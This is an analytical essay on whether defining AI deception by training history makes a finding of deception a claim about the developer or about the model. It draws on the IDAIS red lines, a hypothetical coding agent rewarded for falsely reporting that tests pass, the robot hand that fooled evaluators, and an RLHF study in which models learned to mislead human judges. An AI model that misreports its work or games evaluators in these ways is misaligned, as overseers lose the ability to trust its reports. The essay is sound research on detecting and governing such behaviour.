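# When AI deception is defined by training history, is the developer at fault or the system?

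## What does it mean to define an AI's deception by its training history?

An AI system deceives when its outputs lead people or other systems to believe something false, and the falsehood is more than a mistake. Researchers disagree about what else is required. Some look only at the pattern of outputs, while others look at what the system represents and aims at. One can also look at how the system came to behave as it does. Under a training-history definition, an output is deceptive only if training reinforced outputs of that kind because they misled whoever scored them.

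Defining deception by training history raises the question of whether the company or the system is responsible. Companies choose what to reward in training, who does the scoring and how carefully anyone checks. If an output counts as deceptive because of those choices, a ruling that an AI system deceived someone might be almost entirely a finding about the company's training process.

The question would matter a great deal under a red line, meaning a proposed international prohibition on some AI behaviour or use that would hold whatever the benefits. Scientists and governance experts proposed a red line on deception when they met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The participants included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For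 International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five prohibitions. Four concern dangerous acts: an AI system copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance, acting to increase its power unduly, substantially helping anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or autonomously carrying out cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm. The fifth, headed "Deception", protects the other four by stating that no AI system should "be able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to ...".

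Much of that wording narrows the rule. It excludes lies to customers, because only designers and regulators count as victims. It also excludes lies to regulators about anything but the four dangers, and a single misleading answer is not enough to break it. In other ways the rule is very broad, since it covers what a system can do as well as what it does, whatever the cause of the misunderstanding. Suppose a model repeatedly does badly on a clumsy biology test, and its designers conclude each time that it could not help anyone build a weapon. The model has consistently caused a misunderstanding of the forbidden kind, though hardly anyone would call it deceptive.

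A court, regulator or treaty body applying the red line would therefore need a definition of deception to tell the clumsy test from real deception. The signatories in Beijing called for methods to "operationalize" the red lines before there was any meaningful risk of crossing them, and put the onus on developers to show that their systems would not do so. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), participants in the same dialogues, meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, asked for red lines that are behavioural and verifiable. When 76 experts discussed red lines in London that December, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), they considered clear definitions among the requirements for enforcement, and worried that a system could show one behaviour under test while pursuing other goals in the background.

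*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires developers of very large models to tell the state, within 15 days of discovery, about any model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The requirement applies only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The bill defines "deploy", "model weight" and "property", but not "deceptive". Formal definitions are also missing from some research. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39 percent of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games did not formally define deception.

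### How reward training works

A definition of deception based on training history is hard to understand without knowing roughly how training works. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, first learn to predict text. Developers then refine them by reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model a task, and the model generates an output, or often several. A person, a program that runs a check, or another AI model scores each output. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more probable and outputs like the low-scoring ones less so. The process then repeats with new tasks. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, put a small language model through 100 such adjustments, each using 16 new arithmetic questions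 and eight answers per question. Commercial training runs follow the same steps on a far larger scale.

The evaluator scores an output by how it appears. A false report that the evaluator can't tell from a true one gets the same score, and one that looks better than the true report gets a higher score. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the training algorithm receives the scores but no separate information about what is true.

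### Behaviour, mind or history

The simplest definitions are based on outputs and their effects. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) counts as deceptive any outputs or actions that "reliably mislead other parties", human or machine. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, also require the system to induce false beliefs systematically and "in the pursuit of some outcome other than the truth", though they stress that it needs no literal beliefs or goals. Duan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply much the same definition to cases where a system misleads its developers, who then underestimate or mischaracterise what it can do or tends to do. These definitions are attractive for a tribunal because anyone with access to the system can test it without examining its internals or the company's files. But they also count some mistakes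 as deception. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* lists a model's inaccurate picture of the world among the causes of deceptive outputs, which in a person would simply be error.

European law mostly takes a behavioural approach to AI deception. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The law firm Freshfields summarises deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information "with the objective or effect of deceiving individuals", so the effect alone can be enough. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* states that the ban covers manipulation even if no human intended it, since a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or from reinforcement learning. Training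 history helps explain how the behaviour arose but is not part of the test.

Philosophers have traditionally defined deception by the deceiver's state of mind instead. On the usual account of the human case, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Whether language models have beliefs or intentions is heavily disputed, so Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, uses less demanding concepts. A generalised belief and a generalised desire are internal states that function together to produce behaviour which tends to bring about the desired thing if the believed thing is true. They must also recombine, so that a different belief or a different desire yields different behaviour. A thermostat barely qualifies, because its reading and its target setting combine to switch the heating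 on or off. Thormann objects to behavioural definitions because they blur deception with error, and because a skilled deceiver may behave exactly like an honest system. Both points seem right, but a tribunal that adopted a mental-state definition would have to look inside the network for states that play these roles, and researchers still dispute whether the patterns of activity they have found there count as beliefs.

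Under a training-history definition, the tribunal would need the developer's records to determine what the evaluator scored, what the evaluator could see, and whether the output would have scored as well if the evaluator had known the truth. Two models might produce the same false sentence and only one of them be deceiving, because only one acquired the habit by fooling its evaluators. Park and colleagues lean toward this view in an appendix, where they connect the false beliefs that AI systems cause with outcomes that figured in the systems' training or functioning. The training-history definition is stricter than theirs. Training often rewards something other than truth, such as user approval or victory in a game, but the stricter definition also requires that the output became common because it misled.

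### Deception as a function

Biologists have had to think about deception without minds for a long time, since fireflies deceive without, so far as anyone knows, intending anything. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, wanted one definition to cover fireflies, monkeys and politicians. They call a state M deceptive if and only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. M has the etiological function of causing a misinformative state, or of keeping its target from acquiring some particular piece of information.
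2. M leads to a misinformative state.

The etiological function of a thing is the effect that explains why the thing exists. For an artefact, the explanation is usually a designer's intention. A screwdriver has the function of driving screws because someone made it for that, even if no one ever uses it. For a biological trait, the explanation is natural selection. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but only the pumping explains why hearts exist. Artiga and Paternotte deliberately don't commit to one definition of "misinformative". One measure they accept as compatible with their account, from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, counts a state as misinformative if it lowers the probability of what is true or raises the probability of what is false.

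The appeal to function separates deception from error. A tufted capuchin monkey that mistakenly thinks it has seen a predator gives an alarm call that misinforms the monkeys that hear it. But alarm calls exist because they accurately signaled predators often enough, so misinforming is not their function. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris*, by contrast, imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Their flash pattern exists because it fooled males. Both signals misinform, and only their evolutionary history makes the monkey's call an error and the firefly's flash deception.

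Artiga and Paternotte do not require that the deceiver gain and the victim lose, though most biologists do. White lies help the people who hear them, and some people will tell one even when doing so harms the teller. The omission is convenient for AI because a tribunal using their functional definition would not have to decide what counts as a gain for a language model. It would have to under the test in *AI Deception* (2025), a later work than the survey by Park and colleagues with the same short title, which ties deception to an increase in the signaller's utility.

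Artiga and Paternotte wrote about organisms and people, not trained models. Thormann applies their notion of function to models, holding that a model's internal states may exist because a designer intended them or because they were useful in training. Applying the same notion to outputs gives a training-history definition, under which an output is deceptive if it misleads someone and training reinforced outputs of its kind because they misled evaluators. This definition is narrower than Artiga and Paternotte's in one respect, because a designer's intention alone no longer gives an output a function. If a developer simply instructed a model to lie, the lies would satisfy Artiga and Paternotte's definition but not the training-history one.

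The transfer also carries over an old dispute about which period of selection determines a trait's function. Artiga and Paternotte consider a sudden mutation that makes part of a population misuse a signal. They call this something like collective error, because the misuse has not yet spread through its effects. By the same reasoning, the first false report that a model happens to produce is not deceptive, however misleading it is, but later reports of the same kind can be, once training has rewarded the earlier ones. This leaves open how much reward is needed and how recent it must be. Artiga and Paternotte favour a view on which a trait's function depends on its recent history of selection, and they accept that there may be no principled way to decide what counts as recent. It would be hard to classify a model whose last weeks of training punished a habit that earlier months had rewarded.

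### The test-report example

A hypothetical case illustrates the definition. A coding agent, meaning an AI model that writes and runs software with little supervision, is trained on programming tasks and ends each one with a report to its evaluator. When the agent fails a task, an honest report scores 0, while a false report that all tests pass scores 1 if the evaluator accepts it. The developer audits 10 percent of reports by rerunning the tests. An audit always exposes a false report, which then scores minus 1.

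On average, then, a false report earns

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

against 0 for the honest one, and training favours the false report. How fast the habit spreads depends on the algorithm. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of a false report, as against an honest one, by 1.5. A model that starts by reporting falsely on 2 percent of its failed tasks would do so on about 54 percent of them after ten rounds and on nearly 99 percent after twenty.

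The same report scores 1 when the evaluator believes it and minus 1 when an audit reveals the truth. The reward therefore depends on the evaluator's false belief, which explains why the reports became more common. Each report must also mislead someone to count as deceptive. If a reader put the chance of failure at 40 percent before reading "all tests pass" and at 5 percent afterward, Skyrms's formula gives log₂(0.05/0.40), or minus 3 bits of information about what actually happened. A report that an audit exposes before anyone relies on it is only attempted deception.

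Real training is seldom so tidy, because a habit can spread without earning anything itself. Soubki and colleagues treat reinforcement learning as a form of selection and derive for it the Price equation, a result from evolutionary biology. For any trait that one can read off the outputs alone, the change in its average level over one training step is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s measures how far an output has the trait and ω is the output's new probability divided by its old one. The trait rises if it goes along with whatever training made more probable, and it need not be the cause. In their arithmetic experiment each training question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. Where the suggestions were right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation. No evaluator had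 rewarded a wrong answer, and none had fallen for one.

In a variant of the coding example, the evaluator scores reports only for brevity, and "all tests pass" is shorter than an account of what failed. False reports could spread just as fast and mislead users just as badly. A behavioural definition would count them as deceptive, but the training-history definition would not, because training rewarded them for being short rather than for being false. Evidence that training rewarded a false output is therefore not evidence that it rewarded the output for misleading anyone, and a tribunal would need both.

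Whether a false report counts as deception also depends on how one describes the "kind" of output it belongs to. Across all tasks, most reports that all tests pass may be true, and evaluators may reward them for being informative. On that broad description, the sentence has an honest function, like the alarm call, and its false instances are errors. If the kind is instead "all tests pass, written after a test has failed", the outputs are common because they fool evaluators. The capuchins present the same puzzle. Subordinate monkeys also give alarm calls when there is no predator, which distract dominant animals and leave more food for the caller, and Artiga and Paternotte count those calls as deception. The narrow description seems better for the coding agent, since on failed tasks an honest report was available and training favored the false one only because it fooled the evaluator. But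 the definition doesn't require that choice, and a developer accused of fault would presumably argue for the broad description.

How much checking would have kept the habit from forming? If the developer audits a share p of reports, a false report earns (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, on average. That equals the honest report's 0 when p is 0.5, so the developer would have to audit half of all reports before false ones stopped paying. Rewarding candour makes the job easier. If an honest report of failure earns 0.3, the break-even point comes where 1 − 2p = 0.3, an audit rate of 35 percent. A harsher penalty works too: with audits still at 10 percent and honest reports still at 0, a penalty of 9 for an exposed falsehood brings the average down to nothing. In general, with a reward of h for honesty and a penalty of k for exposure, false reports pay whenever

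p < (1 − h) / (1 + k).

The developer sets all three numbers, and the agent sets none of them.

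## Is a finding based on training history about the developer or about the system?

Since the developer sets the rewards, the penalties and the audit rate, it is tempting to infer that a ruling of deception against the coding agent would really be a ruling about the developer. No one seems to have published that argument from start to finish, but it is easy to assemble:

1. An output is deceptive only if training reinforced outputs of its kind because they misled evaluators.
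2. The developer's reward design and evaluation practices settled which outputs training reinforced, and why.
3. So every finding of deception contains a finding about the developer's training process. (The weak conclusion.)
4. So a finding of deception is about the developer's training process and not about the AI system. (The strong conclusion.)

The first premise is the training-history definition. Much of the second would be familiar to philosophers who discuss functions in language models. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies to these models the view that an outcome counts as a success if past outcomes of that kind helped create or reinforce the tendency to behave that way. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training with natural selection and derives the function of a set of weights from its role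 in reducing the model's errors during training. Both works are about whether language models represent anything, not about blame. It is a further claim that the developer determined what training reinforced, though a plausible one wherever the developer picks the tasks, the evaluators and the scores.

If both premises are true, the weak conclusion follows, but it establishes only that training rewarded outputs for misleading evaluators. That alone doesn't show that anything was wrong with the training process. A research team might deliberately use a gullible evaluator to watch a deceptive habit form, and its training process would then have worked as planned. A process finding, meaning a ruling that something was wrong with the training or evaluation of a system, needs the extra premise that developers ought not to reward outputs for misleading evaluators. The theory of functions can't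 supply this premise because, on the account of success just described, a false report that fools the evaluator is a success. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, makes the general point that a thing's having evolved for some purpose does not show that anyone ought to use it that way. His example is human knuckles, which he suggests arguably evolved for hitting. A red line on deception would supply the missing premise for ordinary commercial training, but the criticism would then rest on the red line rather than on the theory of functions.

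The step from the weak conclusion to the strong one has a more serious gap. A coroner who finds that a man died of asbestos exposure has learned something about both a workplace and the man. Likewise, a finding of deception might concern the training process and still be a system finding, meaning a ruling that a system has a prohibited property or did a prohibited thing. To rule that out, the developer needs another premise, perhaps that a finding is about whatever makes the difference between the cases where it is true and the cases where it is false.

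### Two models with the same weights

That premise seems appealing when two models differ only in their training history. Suppose two companies download the same model and train it on the same programming tasks. Neither company does audits. At the first, a person reads each report and scores it 1 if it convinces them the tests passed and 0 if it admits failure. At the second, a program scores each report 1 if it has fewer than ten words and 0 otherwise. As it happens, the reports of success are all short and convincing, and the admissions of failure are all long.

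Each report then gets the same score at both companies. Since the training algorithm receives only the scores, it makes the same adjustments in both places. If the companies also use the same random numbers and equivalent hardware, they end up with identical weights. Nobody would expect this to happen in practice, but it follows from how reward training works.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) notes that two copies of a language model with identical weights may act differently when given the same input. This is because a model picks each word at random from the options its training allows. The copies still share the same tendencies, so if one falsely reports success on 99 percent of its failed tasks, the other will do so about as often.

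Under the training-history definition, only the first company's model produces deceptive reports, because the second company's false reports spread because they were short, without having to fool anyone. An inspector could test both models on every imaginable task and map every weight without finding a difference. The only difference is in the companies' training records. It therefore seems much more natural to say that a ruling which condemns one model and clears the other is about what the first company did than about the models.

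### Swampman and the sunburn

Philosophers have argued about a similar case for decades. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends in apparent English and seems to write philosophy articles. No one can tell the difference. Davidson held that Swampman still can't recognise those friends, because it has never met them, and means nothing by the word "house", because it never learned the word. In a footnote he allowed that Swampman only needs time to acquire the right sort of history.

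The same verdict follows from theories that derive the content of mental states from their functions, and their functions from past selection. Many people find it hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes two broad responses. Some philosophers drop the historical requirement. Nanay, for example, holds that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, and Piccinini appeals to regular contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction. Others keep the requirement and distrust the intuition that Swampman thinks. Millikan and Neander say this is a mistake like thinking that there could be water without H₂O, which would have seemed natural in 1700. Papineau also defends the historical requirement, though he accepts that one can do useful work on representation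 without it.

Neither camp supports the strong conclusion that a finding of deception is about the company rather than the model. If functions do not depend on history, the two companies' models presumably have the same functions, since they would behave the same way in the same circumstances. (This leaves open what would count as fitness or a goal for a language model.) The training-history definition is then mistaken, and a ruling on deception would be about the systems. If functions do depend on history, they still belong to the things that have the history. Hearts are for pumping blood only because of how they evolved, but that is a fact about hearts. The intuition about Swampman is therefore a reason to doubt the definition, but it doesn't justify accepting the definition and then moving the finding from the model to the company.

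Davidson used sunburn to illustrate how a thing can owe a property to its past. Nobody can be sunburned without a sun, but it doesn't follow that sunburn is not a condition of the skin. If another person's skin were in exactly the same state from some other cause, that person would not be sunburned, though a doctor who could examine only the skin could not tell the two patients apart. Davidson suggested the word "sunnishburn" for the condition the doctor can detect, whether or not the sun caused it.

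An inspector who has the two companies' models but not their records is in the doctor's position. The inspector can establish that both models regularly report success after failing and that readers believe them, which is the equivalent of sunnishburn. The inspector needs the records to tell which of the two conditions is deception, but the condition is in the model either way. Sunburn differs from its lookalike only in being caused by the sun, yet a diagnosis of sunburn is about someone's skin. So the premise that a finding is about whatever makes the difference is false.

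A copy of a system also shares its training history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Swampman resembles Davidson by coincidence, and that no machine copied him from Davidson. Someone who downloads the first company's trained weights does have a copy. Like the original, it often makes false reports because a reader at that company believed earlier ones. The person who downloaded it did no training. If a regulator ruled that this copy deceives, the user would learn something important about the system on their own computer, whoever was responsible for making it that way.

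### Counterfeit money

Sunburn is defined by its history but involves no wrongdoing, so it covers only half of the developer's problem. Counterfeit money involves both. Suppose an employee of a national banknote printer secretly prints a hundred extra notes at night, on the official press with the official paper and ink. No laboratory could distinguish them from the notes printed that afternoon. They are counterfeit because the employee had no authority to print them. "Counterfeit" still describes the notes, even though the employee is the wrongdoer.

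The authorities would have to both withdraw the notes and prosecute the employee. A shopkeeper who had accepted one of the notes in good faith would lose the money. A court would decide whether the notes were counterfeit by looking at what happened on the night shift, but its finding would also apply to the notes, so they could not stay in circulation.

If a finding of deception were only about the training process, a developer could promise to train the next model better and keep selling the current one. That model would still report success on failed tasks, and customers would still believe it.

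The comparison is imperfect. A perfect counterfeit buys as much as a genuine note until someone checks the serial numbers, whereas a false test report does the same harm wherever it came from. The second company's model misleads customers as often as the first's, and a regulator concerned with safety would presumably want to act against both. This is a fair objection to using a training-history definition in a safety rule, but it doesn't help the developer, because it is a reason to pay more attention to what the system does and less to how the developer trained it.

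A dispute about the "misinformative state" in Artiga and Paternotte's definition raises another difficulty for the strong conclusion. Birch, and later Fallis and Lewis, objected to the obvious readings of the phrase. If it means a false belief, insects can't be deceived, assuming they have no beliefs. If Skyrms's measure defines it, the definition includes signals that merely leave something out. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste bad, so seeing a monarch makes it more probable that a viceroy is present, but the monarch isn't deceiving anyone. Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, replied that the state must be a representation with false content, and that the deceptive thing must have the function of causing it by partly copying something else, as a liar's sentence copies what an honest speaker would say.

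The agent's false report fits the revised account well, since it works by reading exactly like a true one. But the finding now depends on other things outside the agent besides its training, namely what an honest report would look like and what the reader came to represent. If depending on the training made the finding about the developer and not the system, then depending on what the reader came to represent would make it about the reader and not the developer.

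### Defeat devices and Volkswagen

Environmental law has for years covered products that perform better under test than in use. A car in an emissions laboratory follows a fixed driving schedule on rollers. Software that recognises the test conditions can run the pollution controls at full strength in the laboratory and turn them down on the road. The legal term for such an arrangement is a defeat device.

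The American definition of a defeat device has two parts. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT 2016) quotes the passenger-car rule, which defines an auxiliary emission control device as any element of design that senses temperature, vehicle speed, engine speed or some other parameter "for the purpose of" switching, adjusting or delaying any part of the emission controls. Under the corresponding heavy-vehicle rule, in eCFR's *§ 86.004-2 Definitions*, such a device is a defeat device if it "reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system" in conditions reasonably expected in normal driving. There are exceptions, such as when the official test substantially includes those conditions. The European definition, reproduced in *Light-Duty Vehicles* by the Dutch approval authority RDW, combines both parts in one sentence with nearly the same wording.

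The "purpose" in these definitions is to control the emission system, not to cheat. Even if an engineer sincerely believed that weaker exhaust treatment on the motorway was harmless, the car would still contain a defeat device unless one of the exceptions applied. The prohibition is also about the car, since no new vehicle of the listed types "shall be equipped with a defeat device". The scientists in Beijing likewise drafted their red line as a limit on what an AI system should be able to do.

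A rule about a product can still impose an obligation on its maker. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the head of the Environmental Protection Agency may designate a vehicle design for investigation. The manufacturer must then show that the design does not unnecessarily weaken the emission controls compared with their performance in the official tests.

Courts have also kept questions about a product separate from questions about its maker. Sidley's *Environmental Update* (2021) describes a French case in which prosecutors alleged that a carmaker, Company X, had deceived consumers about the essential qualities of its vehicles. The French court asked the EU's Court of Justice what "defeat device" meant, because the prosecution was closely linked to that definition. Whether the software met the definition was a separate question from whether the company had deceived its customers.

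Volkswagen is the best-known example. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with a defeat device used to cheat on emissions tests. In January 2017 it agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. The department also announced the indictment of six executives and employees and the appointment of a monitor to oversee the parent company.

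Volkswagen then pleaded guilty to three charges, all about conduct. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy* lists them as conspiracy to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act; obstruction of justice; and importing goods by means of false statements. To prove these charges at trial, prosecutors would have needed evidence of what people at the company knew, agreed and said. They would not have needed that evidence to show that the cars contained a defeat device, because the cars would have contained one even if a programmer had written the code by accident.

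So a finding about a product can be the first step toward penalties on its maker without being a finding about the maker alone. However, the case doesn't fully answer the developer, because whether a car has a defeat device depends on how the car works now. Two cars with the same software both have one, whoever wrote it. We need the banknote example to show that a property fixed by history can belong to a product.

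### Four questions that the strong conclusion runs together

Much of the strong conclusion's appeal comes from treating four questions as one: what caused the behaviour, what has the prohibited property, who was at fault, and who must answer for it. The party who must answer for the behaviour has to explain, repair, pay or stop, whether or not they did wrong. In each of the cases so far, the four questions have different answers.

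| | What caused it? | What has the property? | Who was at fault? | Who must answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night-shift banknotes | Printing without authority | The notes | The employee | The employee, though an innocent holder loses the money |
| Volkswagen's diesels | Software that the company installed | The cars | The company, by its own plea | The company, through penalties and a monitor |
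| The test-report agent | Rewards for reports that evaluators wrongly believed | The reports, and the agent that tends to produce them | Not settled by the finding of deception | Probably the developer, depending on the law |

Even when the question is what caused the false reports, the developer's training process is only part of the answer. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines arguments that language models lack mental states because of how they were trained. On some of these arguments, training already explains the behaviour, so there is no need to posit a mental capacity. On others, the training rules out mental states as part of the explanation. Bender and colleagues, for example, argued in 2021 that the text such models generate has no communicative intent behind it, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. The developer reasons similarly that because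 training explains the false reports, the system contributes nothing to them.

But the two explanations are compatible. Training explains why the weights have their values. The weights, together with the task and some random choices, explain why the agent writes "all tests pass" on a particular occasion. Papineau reports a related objection to historical theories from Schulte, who argues that what a mental state tends to do now depends on its intrinsic properties and not on its past. Papineau thinks the objection fails as an argument about what representation is, but it seems right about causes. A full account of the false report therefore has to mention the agent.

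An agent that produces deceptive reports on most of its failed tasks has a stable tendency to do so, and anyone deciding whether to use the agent would want to know about that tendency. A developer might say that the individual reports are deceptive but the agent is not, and the definition does apply primarily to outputs. But the Beijing red line covers what a system can do consistently, which is closer to a tendency than to any single report.

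The difference between fault and answerability is clearest when more than one company is involved. Suppose the developer pays a contractor to score the agent's reports, and the contractor promises to rerun every test but secretly reruns none. The agent learns to report success whether or not its tests passed. The developer's rewards and the contractor's missing checks together caused the agent's habit. The contractor is plainly at fault, and whether the developer is too depends on how carefully it supervised the contractor. Either way, customers would still expect the developer to fix the agent, and a regulator would probably order it to. A finding that the agent is deceptive therefore settles very little about who is at fault or who has to fix it.

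### Functions without intentions

The source of a deceptive function matters for fault. Artiga and Paternotte allow two sources, intention and natural selection. Bill Clinton's statement that he "did not have sexual relations with that woman" had the function of producing a false belief because he intended it to, so finding it deceptive on this ground requires finding an intention. A firefly's false mating signal got its function from natural selection, which implies nothing about what anyone intended.

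A developer sets up the selection in training deliberately but may not want everything it produces, just as a dog breeder who selects for flat faces may also get unwanted breathing trouble. The developer of the coding agent wanted working code but also got false reports. Because the training-history definition counts only what training reinforced, a finding of deception doesn't show whether the developer planned the deception or wanted an honest system.

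People too can deceive without intending to, if the functional account applies to them. Desperate academic job-seekers are sometimes advised to present a calm, confident professional persona at the interview instead of being themselves. A candidate may follow this advice thinking only of getting the job. But the persona persists among candidates because it misleads hiring committees, which tend to reject people who seem very nervous. On a functional account, the candidate is therefore deceptive, because the behaviour's function is to mislead, but not deceitful, because deceit requires an intention to mislead.

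Women in Renaissance Venice put belladonna extract in their eyes to enlarge their pupils, because people found large pupils beautiful. One modern explanation of the attraction is that pupils widen with sexual arousal, so the drops gave a false impression of interest. If that is right, the women were deceptive, but they could not have known it, and it would be absurd to blame them.

The hiring committee's position resembles the developer's. Its members choose whom to reward, judge by appearances, and keep the misleading persona in circulation through their habits. We might advise them to check references more carefully, but nobody would say that a candidate's misleading performance is a fact about the committee and not about the candidate. The developer, like the committee, is among the deceived, since its own evaluators are the first to believe the agent's false reports. Being deceived doesn't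 in itself excuse the developer, because carelessness can make people easy to fool. But it makes the strong conclusion look strange under a rule like the Beijing red line, which includes a system's designers among the people it protects from being misled.

Some philosophers want to drop intention from the definition of deception to make it easier to hold developers responsible. In *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Judith Simon argues that intentions are often impossible to establish and that deception does the same harm without them. She compares this choice of definition to discrimination law, where a complainant may have to prove an intention to discriminate (disparate treatment) or only that a practice affects groups differently (disparate impact). She thinks intention still matters to blame, but that powerful companies should also answer for harm they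 cause by negligence.

Simon's proposal is based on a system's effects, which a complainant can often show from outside the company. The training-history definition doesn't require intention either, but proof under it depends on the developer's own records. So although this definition seems to make every finding about the developer, in practice it could make findings against developers harder to obtain.

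## Do reward design and evaluation practices really produce deception?

The test-report example shows arithmetically how a reward could produce false reports, but its agent is imaginary. The argument's second premise, that the developer's choices determined which outputs training reinforced and why, is a claim about real training runs. The best evidence for it would come from training the same model twice with one choice changed and counting the misleading outputs each time. A few researchers have done this. Others compare a model before and after training, or early and late in a single run, which leaves more room for other explanations.

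Even a clean experiment may leave it unclear what the reward was for. A tribunal that applied a training-history definition would have to tell three patterns apart:

- Direct reward: an output scored well because it misled the evaluator.
- Side effect: training rewarded something else, and misleading outputs became more common along with it.
- No traceable reward: the system misleads people, but nobody can find a reward in its training that explains why.

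Only direct reward clearly meets the definition. The agent that learned to write "all tests pass" because the sentence is short is an example of a side effect. The 2025 survey *AI Deception* instead sorts the incentives behind deception into imitation of training data, misspecified rewards and goals that generalise badly. A tribunal couldn't simply borrow that list, because "misspecified rewards" covers both a reward for brevity and a reward for persuasiveness, and only the second reinforces misleading people.

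### When fooling the evaluator pays

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. People judged its attempts from video, and training reinforced the attempts they preferred. *Framings of Deceptive Alignment* recounts that the hand ended up between the ball and the camera, where it only appeared to be holding the ball. OpenAI reported that the team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

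This is an anecdote, but it fits direct reward about as well as a real case can. The false impression earned the reward, and the habit went away once evaluators could see what the hand was doing, so the choice of camera view, an evaluation practice, was part of the cause. *Framings of Deceptive Alignment* calls this "Goodhart deception", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. It requires no goal or agency by the system, since training only reinforced whatever scored well.

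Seven years later, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training does the same to language models. Most earlier experiments had produced misleading models on purpose, by instructing them to deceive or by designing rewards that invited cheating. Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard training method. Having people score every output costs too much, so developers usually collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to imitate them and do the scoring.

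One of the two tasks was reading comprehension. The model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose an answer and argue for it. The researchers tried two reward models. The general one was trained on the preferences of visitors to ChatbotArena, a public website for comparing chatbots. The task-specific one was trained on the judgments of people who had evaluated this kind of argument without a time limit.

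The other task was programming. In a pilot study, people who checked programs wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests for each one. The researchers imitated this with an automatic reward, which gave a program 1 point if it passed the two easiest of the available tests and 0 otherwise. Each problem had 34 tests on average, so a program could earn the full reward and still be badly wrong.

Real people then judged outputs from the models before and after training, without knowing which was which. On the reading task, 35 evaluators hired online had three minutes per answer. On the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

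| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more accurate after training, but between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes in judging them than before. The evaluators had not grown lazy, since the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

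The evaluators' comments help explain this. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the fabrications were more convincing after training, and one evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of its made-up statistics. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator tried, but afterward wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests.

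A before-and-after comparison can't show that the flaw in the reward made the models more misleading, since any further training might have made their outputs more persuasive. But Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is close to the ideal experiment, and it supports the second premise, because much of the misleading went away with a more accurate evaluator. The better reward was available only because the tasks came with answers that people had worked out carefully and without time limits. Collecting such answers is usually too expensive for training at scale.

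In the study, the people whom the models misled had not scored anything during training. Reward models and pairs of tests did the scoring. A developer might object that a program which passes two tests has really passed them, so no one was fooled until later.

That objection fails. The developer used those two tests to judge whether the program was correct, and judged wrongly. With complete tests, the same program would have scored 0. The wrong programs were rewarded because the evaluator made a mistake, so this is direct reward.

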